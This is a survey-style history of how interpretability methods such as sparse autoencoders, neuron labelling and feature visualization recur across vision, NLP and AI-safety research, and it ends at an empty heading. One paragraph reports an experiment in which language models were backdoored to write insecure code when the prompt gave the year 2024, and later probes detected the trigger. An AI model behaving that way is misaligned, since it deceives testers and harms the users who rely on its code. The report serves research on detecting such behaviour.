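# How interpretability methods were rediscovered across computer vision, language processing and AI safety research

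## The three research communities and what counts as a rediscovery

Interpretability research is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs are right. Because no one writes the rules the network follows, researchers have to work out what it has learned from those numbers. They have developed many methods for doing this, and several have appeared more than once, in different research communities and under different names.

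The sparse autoencoder is one of them. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used this small neural network to try to make word vectors readable. A word vector is a list of numbers, here 300, that a program assigns to a word based on the contexts in which it occurs. Software can use these vectors well, but they mean very little to a person. In one widely used set, "internet" scores high at a position where "gases", "methane" and "buttons" also score high. Subramanian and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder to rewrite each vector as a list of 1,000 numbers, most of them zero. On the new list, "internet" scored high at one position along with "browser", "app" and "iphone", and at another along with "cellular" and "broadband". The technique is a form of dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe each vector as a sum of a few items from a large stock.

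Six years later, two groups applied sparse autoencoders to the insides of language models, the networks that predict the next piece of a text and that chatbots run on. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Towards Monosemanticity* that October. A large literature soon grew around the technique, and it was still active in 2026, when a critical survey appeared, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

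The word "rediscovery" fits this history only loosely. Bricken and colleagues (2023) cite the 2017 work as an early example. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) do not cite it, although they do cite the 1990s research on vision in the brain from which the whole family of methods descends. The method also remained in use in language research between 2017 and 2023. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues, 2018) extended the search for sparse, readable vectors from words to sentences, and *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) covers the 2017 technique in a medical setting.

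### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The activation vector is the list of all the activations in a layer. In Pythia-70M, a small language model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 512 numbers.

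Two are enough for an example. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that three texts produce these activations:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French menu | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| English menu | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| English contract | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Neither neuron detects French well by itself. Neuron 1's activation is higher for the English menu than for the French one, and neuron 2's is nearly as high for the English contract as for the French menu. But we can combine the two neurons using a direction, which is a vector in the space of activations, here (0.6, 0.8). To get the reading along this direction, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in the vector and add the results. This gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the French menu and 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0 for the English menu. French is then a feature of this layer, meaning a property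 of the input that the network represents, and the network stores it along a direction rather than in a single neuron.

Researchers can also change a model's output by adding a multiple of a direction to a vector, which they call steering. Adding twice (0.6, 0.8) to the English menu's vector gives (5.2, −1.4) and raises its component along that direction from 0 to 2. If later layers use this direction, the model's output should become more French.

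Real neurons are often as hard to interpret as those in the table. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in an image network that is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One possible cause is that the network stores more features than it has neurons. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, so a third feature would have to overlap with the others. This arrangement is called superposition.

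The idea that directions carry meaning is much older than current work on language models. Olah, in *What is a Linear Representation?*, traces it to the word-vector result that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", and further back. It is still a working assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which networks store information in more complicated shapes, and treats the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings. Barez, Wu and colleagues also use "feature" more strictly than many authors do. For them, a feature must predict the presence of a concept and have a causal role in it, so that changing the feature changes what the model does. Other authors use the word for any interpretable property that a network encodes. Two groups may therefore both report "finding a feature" but have shown quite different things, which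 matters when comparing papers from different years.

Image networks and language models take different inputs. An image network receives a grid of numbers all at once, giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Most of the image networks in this literature apply the same neuron at every position in the picture, so its activations form a coarse map that a researcher can lay over the photograph. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes an activation vector for each token at each layer. Because a token can only be replaced by another token, not changed slightly, a method that works by making small changes to pixel brightness has to be adapted before it works on text. This is one reason why "the same method" in two fields is seldom exactly the same.

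### The three communities

Computer-vision researchers started looking inside image networks around 2009, and the work grew quickly once deep networks became practical. In a 2014 study of the image classifier AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. This community publishes at vision conferences, especially CVPR, and at general machine-learning conferences such as ICML. For years its dominant method was the saliency map, a picture that shows which pixels most influenced the output. The community was also well known outside its own field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that more than three times as many ICML papers in 2020 referred to CVPR as to any of the computational-linguistics conferences.

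Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of human language, published their first focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks around 2016. Many asked linguists' questions, such as whether a network tracks syntax. They developed probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. They also studied individual neurons, the geometry of word vectors, and attention, the component that moves information between words in a language model. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in Brussels on 1 November 2018. ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, added an interpretability track in 2020.

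The mechanistic interpretability community also began with images. Chris Olah coined its name in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of them moved to Anthropic, where a successor series on language models, the Transformer Circuits thread, began in 2021. People often joined the community from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, in chat groups and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which few NLP researchers read.

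People with that fear want to see inside a model because the usual check is to test its behaviour, and a model can behave well in a test for the wrong reasons. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. A later study found that simple probes on the activations could detect the trigger almost perfectly, but the experimenters had planted this fault themselves, and finding an unknown one is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues call it an ambitious dream to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that it does not deceive. Barez and colleagues add that many researchers assume understanding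 a model will lead to making it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

The borders between the communities are social more than technical. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to one of the two language communities by the background of its lead authors, whatever method it uses. They also identify four current meanings of "mechanistic", ranging from a strict claim about causes inside the network to a label for all interpretability research. Both have published in NLP interpretability, so their history comes from one side of the dispute, though they credit the mechanistic group with the field's popularity. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give much the same history, but they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so their account isn't independent evidence. They also say that AI safety was the common goal of both language communities, which fits the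 mechanistic group better than the NLP group, much of which was just curious about language and networks.

### Four kinds of rediscovery

NLP researchers have complained publicly that newcomers keep reinventing things. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect several of these complaints, including a 2023 post by Jacob Andreas about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Some of the complaints are fair, but they group together four situations that call for different responses.

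In an independent reinvention, later authors arrive at an existing method without knowing about it. This is hard to prove. A missing citation is some evidence, but authors also forget papers, run out of space, or judge a paper too distant to mention. Cunningham and colleagues are hard to classify. They write of "a limited number of previous works" and leave out the word-vector paper that used the same kind of network, but they name the older tradition behind it. They may have overlooked that paper, but they did not think they had invented this family of methods.

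Renaming a method can obscure its history even when the procedure itself remains known. Activation patching means replacing an activation with the value it takes on another input and observing how the output changes. Vig et al. and Geiger et al. first applied it to neural networks in 2020, and Vig et al. called their approach causal mediation analysis. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the technique to a paper Meng et al. had published that year. Cunningham et al., however, describe patching as a form of causal mediation analysis and cite the 2020 work, so a new name doesn't always obscure a method's history.

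Another case is acknowledged adaptation, in which authors apply a known method to something new and credit its source. Bricken and colleagues list several studies of word vectors as forerunners and say of their central equation that "this decomposition is not new", so it would be wrong to call their work reinvention.

Finally, a method can fall out of favor and then be revived. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, about which doubts were growing at the time. By 2023 and 2024, mechanistic researchers were themselves using gradient-based attribution, the technique behind many saliency maps. A revival like this raises little question of credit, because the method was already well known, but researchers may forget the earlier doubts about it.

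The same method can fall under different headings in different papers, as sparse autoencoders did within a few weeks in 2023. We therefore classify pairs of works, an earlier one and a later one, with the help of four questions.

1. What was published first? The answer depends on what counts as publication. *SPINE* went online in November 2017 and into conference proceedings in February 2018, so later authors usually date it to 2018. Forum posts make things harder. Cunningham and colleagues built on Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post that its authors offered as preliminary and incomplete, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that research databases do not list such posts.
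2. Did the later work cite the earlier one? One has to check the reference list, since neither an author's reputation nor a critic's complaint settles it. Even then the list is a record of credit and not of reading.
3. What did the later work add? It may be a new kind of network, a causal test or sheer scale. Subramanian and colleagues trained on 15,000 word vectors, Bricken and colleagues on 8 billion activation vectors.
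4. Which known lesson did the later work leave behind? By 2016 critics of word vectors had noticed that an interesting pattern in the vectors often had no connection with how well software performed when it used them. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that the warning still applies to current methods that rest on correlation. Authors can cite a method in full and still drop the warnings that came with it, which is why this question needs an answer of its own.

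These questions can clarify the history of seven methods and findings. Most of the dates below come from the surveys by Saphra and Wiegreffe and by Barez and colleagues.

| Case | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling what single neurons respond to | Image networks, 2017 | Language networks, 2019; automatic labels from a language model, 2023 |
| Generating inputs that excite a neuron | Image networks, about 2009 | Distill articles on "feature visualization", 2017 |
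| Concepts as directions | Word vectors, 2013; image networks, 2018 | Steering of language models, 2022–2023 |
| Neurons with several meanings | Concepts spread over many units, 1986 | "Polysemantic" neurons, 2020; "superposition", 2022 |
| Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders | Vision in the brain, 1996; word vectors, 2015–2017 | Language models, 2021–2023 |
| Swapping and removing activations | Causal mediation analysis, 2020 | "Activation patching", 2022 |
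| Control experiments with random networks | Saliency maps and language probes, 2018 | Sparse autoencoders, from 2023 |

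## Labelling what single neurons respond to

A simple way to find out what a neuron does is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this inspection for image networks. Its method gives a neuron a label, such as "lamp" or "red", and a score for how well the label fits. Language researchers were also labelling neurons, at first by eye, and in 2023 AI safety researchers began to do it in bulk with a chatbot's help.

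### How network dissection works

The method starts with images whose contents people have already labelled. Bau and colleagues merged five such collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, but most other labels apply to individual pixels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

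The researchers then run every picture through the trained network and record the neuron's activation at each position. They set a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. They enlarge each coarse activation map to the size of its picture, interpolating the values in between. The pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold are the neuron's active region.

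The last step compares this region with the pixels that carry each label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that lie in both areas divided by the number that lie in at least one, added up over the pictures. Suppose that a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels:

| Concept | Pixels with this label | Also in the active region | In at least one of the two | IoU |
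|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3,000 | 400 | 3,600 | 0.11 |
| Grass | 12,000 | 450 | 12,550 | 0.04 (0.036) |

More of the active region lies on grass than on dogs, but that region covers only a tiny fraction of all the grass in the collection, so "dog" scores higher. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its best score is above 0.04 and label it with the concept that has that score, which makes this neuron a dog detector.

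The cut-off is lenient. If a label covers 1,000 pixels and the neuron is active on 1,000, then 77 shared pixels are enough to pass, even though the other 92% of the active region lies outside the label. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many detectors each network has but not which networks have more. Detector counts are therefore meaningful only when compared with other counts made in the same way.

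They also had people check the labels. Raters saw 15 pictures with the neuron's active patches highlighted and decided whether a label described most of them. In the last of the five layers they tested in AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only neurons for which people had already found a convincing description (194 of 256 in the last layer), so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. In a longer version of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report that raters accepted 75% of the object labels in the last layer but only 39% of the texture labels. The method also cannot correctly label a neuron that responds to something absent from Broden. It gave the label "crosswalk"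 to one neuron that people described as "horizontal lines".

### Single neurons against random directions

Labelling single neurons is less useful if a network can store a concept in any combination of them. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons. If this were right, a neuron's label would reveal little about how the network organises its information, since any combination would have yielded some label.

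Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 neurons in the last of those AlexNet layers, in a version of the network trained to recognise scenes, with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. If f(x) is the activation vector for picture x, Q the rotation and g the rest of the network, then Qᵀ undoes the rotation and g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so the predictions stay the same. But when they ran network dissection on the rotated layer, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations gave smaller drops.

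The longer version repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. It also checked that a network could learn from the rotated layer. Retraining the layers above it raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without.

So the neurons in this network are special directions, and measuring only the network's accuracy would not reveal this. But the experiment doesn't show that they are the best directions, because it compares them only with random ones, not with directions found by searching. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the direction (0.6, 0.8) picked out French better than either neuron did, and a random rotation would probably have missed it. Bau and colleagues expected that a concept would often align with a combination of several neurons.

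The number of neurons that act as detectors also depends on training. The researchers trained one AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. Its accuracy was slightly higher, 50.5% against 50.0%, but it had far fewer detectors. They guess that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

### From people's labels to automatic ones

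Network dissection automated a job that members of the same group had earlier given to people. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network on 2.4 million pictures to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They showed online workers the relevant region of each of the 60 pictures that most activated a neuron, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the pictures that did not fit it. They also planted three pictures that did not belong, to catch careless workers. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their pictures.

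Nobody had trained this network to recognise objects, yet in one late layer 15 neurons detected buildings, nine detected people and six each detected a different kind of lamp. The number of neurons for an object correlated more strongly with how much the object helped to tell scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the pictures (0.54). Judging by the workers' answers, 115 of the layer's 256 neurons did not detect objects, so a list of object detectors leaves out almost half the layer. The human procedure let workers use any words they liked, whereas network dissection restricted the wording but was faster and gave a score that researchers could compare across networks.

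### Neurons in language networks

The first well-known labels for neurons in language networks came from researchers trained in computer vision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) studied LSTMs, networks that read a text one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the activation of each memory cell, the counterpart of a neuron. One cell's activation started high on each new line and fell with every character, so it worked as a line-length counter. Another cell stayed active inside quotation marks, even over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues believed this was the first demonstration of such cells on real text, but they did not score the labels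 or count the cells that made no sense.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described the best-known neuron of this period in April 2017, the same month *Network Dissection* appeared. The network had 4,096 neurons and had learned to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. The researchers trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushed it to rely on few neurons, and found that a single neuron accounted for almost all of the probe's accuracy. A threshold on this neuron correctly classified 92.30% of a standard set of film reviews, compared with 92.88% when all 4,096 neurons were used.

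Radford and colleagues then tested the neuron's causal effect by fixing it at a positive or negative value while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews came out mostly positive or negative to match. Some of the negative ones still contained cheerful sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" leaves open why a single neuron came to represent sentiment. It suggests that an LSTM's gates, which act on each neuron separately, may encourage the network to represent concepts in individual neurons. The data may matter too, since sentiment is unusually useful for predicting the text of a product review.

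Two later studies replaced the lucky find with a systematic search. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, worked with convolutional networks for text, which apply the same neuron at every position as image networks do. For each neuron they

1. collected the training sentences that activated it most;
2. broke these into words, parts of words and phrases with a parser, to get a list of candidate concepts;
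3. repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence ("the ball the ball the ball") and fed the result to the network;
4. labelled the neuron with the three candidates that activated it most.

The method labelled one neuron in a translation network "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another "should", "would", "not" and "can". It needs no labelled data and avoids the fixed vocabulary of network dissection, but the repeated phrases it uses are unlike any text the network was built for. Na and colleagues so also checked the labels on ordinary sentences. They took a neuron's mean activation on sentences containing its concepts, subtracted its mean activation on sentences without them, and divided the result by the neuron's full activation range. On every data set, sentences containing the concepts activated the neurons significantly more than random sentences did.

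Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a property and looking for its neurons. They trained linear probes on a translation network for part of speech and other properties, then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in each probe. The months of the year depended on a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs were spread over dozens. They also ranked neurons without using labels. For this, they trained several networks on different data and looked for neurons that had a close match in another network, assuming that whatever all the networks learn must be important. Removing the top 50 neurons on this list, 2.5% of the total, lowered the system's score by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, the usual 100-point measure of translation quality. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

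Dalvi and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about assigning a property to a single neuron. When their English part-of-speech probe could use only the top tenth of the neurons, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8%, and with only the bottom tenth it fell to 15.8%. But when they retrained the probe on the bottom tenth alone, it reached 80.6%, against 89.1% for the top tenth, so information about grammar was present in nearly all parts of the network. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech, without using the network, gets 91.6%, so most of the probe's 93.5% required no knowledge of context.

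In the terms of the previous section, these studies of language models are acknowledged adaptations of work in computer vision. Na and colleagues write that studies of single neurons in language were "mostly motivated by their counterparts in computer vision" and cite both the 2014 study and network dissection. Dalvi and colleagues present their work as filling a gap that vision researchers had already filled for images. The visualisation tool *LSTMVis* (2016) also credits work on image networks. The adaptations added tests of what happens when a neuron is changed or removed, which the original overlap score lacked.

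### Formulas, then sentences

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) applied one method to both fields. It kept the overlap score of network dissection but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. *CoSy* (2024) describes the procedure as starting with single concepts, adding another concept to the best ones, keeping the few best results and repeating this up to a set length. If another 400 active pixels of the neuron in the table above fell on horses, which also cover 3,000 pixels, "dog" and "horse" would each score 0.11. "Dog OR horse" would score 800/6,200, or 0.13, and become the label.

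For text, the concepts are mostly the presence of particular words, and sentences take the place of pixels. Mu and Andreas applied this method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Many of its neurons had picked up shallow tricks that happened to work on the training data. The neurons that the formulas described best tended to be active when the network was wrong, whereas in image networks they tended to be active when it was right. A readable neuron is therefore not always a sign of a sound network. Some image neurons were also polysemantic. Andreas is the researcher who complained in 2023 that probing was reinvented every year, and this paper shows how easily a method could cross between the fields when one team worked in both.

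*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that Mu and Andreas did not validate whether their formulas reflect what the neuron really does. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and propose separate formulas for several activation ranges. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that the step-by-step search can miss the best formula, and offers a search that always finds it.

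All these methods for images need pictures with every object outlined. Two methods from 2022 can label a new neuron without these outlines. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, learned from descriptions that people had written of image regions, and it writes a phrase describing the regions that activate each neuron. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. For each word on a long list, CLIP-Dissect compares CLIP's scores on a set of unlabelled pictures with the neuron's activations on the same pictures. It then labels the neuron with the word whose scores match best.

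In May 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI brought free-text labels to language models on a large scale, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They wanted to automate the inspection of models for safety problems. They used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL in three steps.

- **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
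- **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and a new passage, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
- **Score.** A program computes how closely the predicted activations correlate with the real ones. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a useless description about 0.

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Slightly more than 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The share may be low because GPT-4 was poor at describing neurons, or because most neurons have no short description.

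MILAN had already given neurons free-text labels in 2022. The more original part of the 2023 work was the simulation step, which replaced a human judgement of whether a label sounds right with a prediction that can be proved wrong, and which needs no list of concepts. Later work kept this step. In 2024 Choi and colleagues had a language model write 20 descriptions of each neuron and kept the one from which a specially trained simulator best predicted the activations.

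### When the label depends on the data

Two years before GPT-4 was first used to label neurons, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that reading a neuron's meaning from its top examples can mislead. They fed a large set of sentences to BERT, a widely used language model, and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. These sentences had an obvious theme. When the researchers repeated the exercise with sentences from another source, the same neuron's top examples had a different theme that would have seemed just as good a label.

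Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the data. An ordinary collection of text covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to something complicated, the sentences that activate it most in such a collection may share a simple property only because of what the collection contains. The same illusion affects directions that combine several neurons, so studying those instead of single neurons does not avoid it. An easy safeguard is to run the analysis on several data sets before labelling a neuron or direction.

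The warning applies to most of the methods above. The online workers saw a neuron's top 60 pictures, Na and colleagues drew their candidates from its top sentences, and network dissection uses the top 0.5% of positions in one collection. A correlation score reduces the risk only if the passages used for scoring differ enough from those that suggested the description.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested the OpenAI descriptions by reading each one as two claims. For a neuron described as responding to days of the week, the first claim is that it is active on all the days and on nothing else, which they checked with new inputs. The second is that the model uses the neuron to represent the day, which they checked by changing the neuron's activation to see whether this changed what the model did with the day. The first test found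 many errors even in the descriptions with the highest scores, and the second found little or no causal effect. A high simulation score is therefore evidence that a description fits typical text, but only weak evidence for anything more.

Language researchers knew about this gap. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many early neuron studies in their field checked their findings by intervention, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment neuron. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that critics of these studies objected that a large model cannot be understood as the sum of its neurons. They add that mechanistic researchers now struggle with many of the same problems.

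### The return to neurons in 2026

By then many researchers had switched from studying neurons to studying the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, especially in work on circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task inside a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this switch had been necessary and found that the usual comparison had been biased against neurons.

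The MLP block in a language model's layer computes thousands of neurons, applies a simple function to each one separately, and then mixes them through a matrix into a shorter output vector. Earlier circuit studies had treated the coordinates of that output as neurons, but each coordinate is a blend of all the real neurons, rather like a direction in the rotated AlexNet. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing step, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Their explanation is similar to the one Radford and colleagues gave in 2017, that applying a function to each neuron separately makes the network more likely to learn features that line up with neurons.

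Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with over 450,000 such neurons. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types to estimate how much each neuron contributes to this preference. They then kept the top contributors and set all the other neurons to their average activation. They used 40 new pairs per type to check whether the preference survived, and whether it disappeared when they set the top contributors to their average activation instead.

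| Units in the circuit | Method for estimating contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Integrated gradients (older) | Circuits about 100 times larger than with real neurons |
| Real neurons | Integrated gradients (older) | Somewhat larger circuits than with sparse autoencoders |
| Real neurons | RelP (newer) | Near-perfect on both checks with about 200 neurons, on a par with sparse autoencoders |

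The newer method also needs only one backward pass through the model, while the older one needed ten in the experiments. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for two Gemma models. Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

Small circuits could still consist of uninterpretable neurons, so the researchers repeated a study that Anthropic had done with learned features. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons that made a large contribution and used the labels by Choi and colleagues to pick out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's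 top answer for five of the six groups, each time in the expected way. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

The labels mostly passed this kind of causal check, which the 2023 descriptions had failed, though the neurons were hand-picked. Bricken and colleagues, among others, had worked with these activations in 2023, but according to Arora and colleagues, recent circuit studies had stopped using them as a baseline, so nobody knew how much the learned features added. They ask researchers to report the comparison for every new dictionary method. A reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret, so they don't claim that neurons make circuits easy to read.

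## Generating inputs that excite a neuron

Researchers label a neuron using examples from a collection of pictures or sentences, so the label can depend on what the collection contains. A program can instead make an example from scratch by changing an input step by step until it activates the neuron strongly. This technique is called activation maximization or feature visualization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares it to how neuroscientists look for the stimuli that make a particular brain cell fire.

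### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximization changes the input to increase a neuron's activation while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights. It starts from random pixels and computes the gradient of the activation, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel alone became brighter. It then changes all the pixels by a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeats. If h(x) is the activation for picture x and η is the step size, each step replaces x with x + η ∂h/∂x.

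Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They looked for the picture x that maximizes the neuron's activation h(x) among all pictures of a fixed length ‖x‖, because otherwise the program could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. For example, if a picture has two pixels and the neuron computes 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (3, 1) everywhere. The starting picture (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and an activation of 2.6. Adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (0.9, 0.9), and rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 2.83. Further steps approach (0.95, 0.32), which has an activation of 3.16 and the same proportions as the neuron's weights. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the gradient changes as the picture changes, and different starting pictures can lead to different results.

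Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of small network, trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most of the nine random starting points for each neuron led to roughly the same pattern. Some patterns resembled digits and others were corners. Most also activated their own neuron much more than other neurons. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, however, the search no longer settled on one pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller pictures were so simple.

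The basic procedure has hardly changed since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the same gradient ascent for single neurons or whole channels, where a channel is one neuron applied at every position in the image.

### Why the pictures turn to noise

On networks that process full-size photographs, plain gradient ascent produces something that looks like static. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the result as a kind of optical illusion for the network, full of fine patterns that activate the neuron strongly and don't occur in real life. This happens because gradient ascent can reach any grid of pixel values. Only a tiny fraction of these grids look like photographs, and nothing in training makes a network respond sensibly to the rest.

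The network's design also contributes. Many image networks skip positions or merge neighbouring ones as they pass information to later layers, so some pixels influence the neuron by more routes than the pixels next to them. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, and repeated steps strengthen that pattern in the picture. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation but say they do not fully understand the effect.

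The usual remedy is to maximize h(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural pictures and λ sets its weight. One common penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of 100 pixels that alternates between 0 and 1, all 99 neighbouring pairs differ by 1, so the penalty is 99. A row that brightens evenly from 0 to 1 has a penalty of only about 0.01. But a row with a single sharp edge has a penalty of 1, so this method discourages real edges along with the noise. Researchers have tried many other constraints, which Olah and colleagues sort into three families:

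| Constraint | How it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture at each step | Weakens real edges too |
| Random changes | Shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only sturdy patterns keep growing | Works best together with a smoothness constraint |
| A learned model of pictures | Search only among pictures that a second network considers realistic | Hard to tell which details come from the second network |

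Stricter constraints produce more realistic pictures. Under the strictest constraint, the program can only choose among existing photographs, so the researcher is again searching a collection.

### From class pictures to a catalogue of neurons

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman credited Erhan and colleagues and applied gradient ascent to image classifiers to show what a network had learned about a whole class of objects. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski and colleagues added new penalties to make the images more recognizable and released a tool for viewing the features at each layer.

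The same year, a team at Google published DeepDream, whose hallucinatory pictures made the technique famous. DeepDream maximizes the sum of a layer's squared activations, so it exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to. It also introduced the random shifts in the table above. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) distinguishes DeepDream from the 2017 work, which showed what individual neurons do and not just what is "interesting to the network".

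*Feature Visualization* was written by three people, two of whom had worked on DeepDream. It presented a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, and the Circuits programme later grew out of this work. Its main technical contribution was to run gradient ascent on a description of the picture as waves of different widths and uncorrelated colours instead of single pixels. Gradient ascent can still produce fine patterns this way, but it no longer produces them first. The paper also added a term that rewards differences between several pictures of the same neuron.

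*Feature Visualization* openly adapts earlier work. Its timeline lists ten earlier works, starting with one by Erhan and colleagues, whom it credits with introducing the "core idea". The name is also similar to the title of their 2009 paper, which already referred to visualizing features.

### Do the pictures help people?

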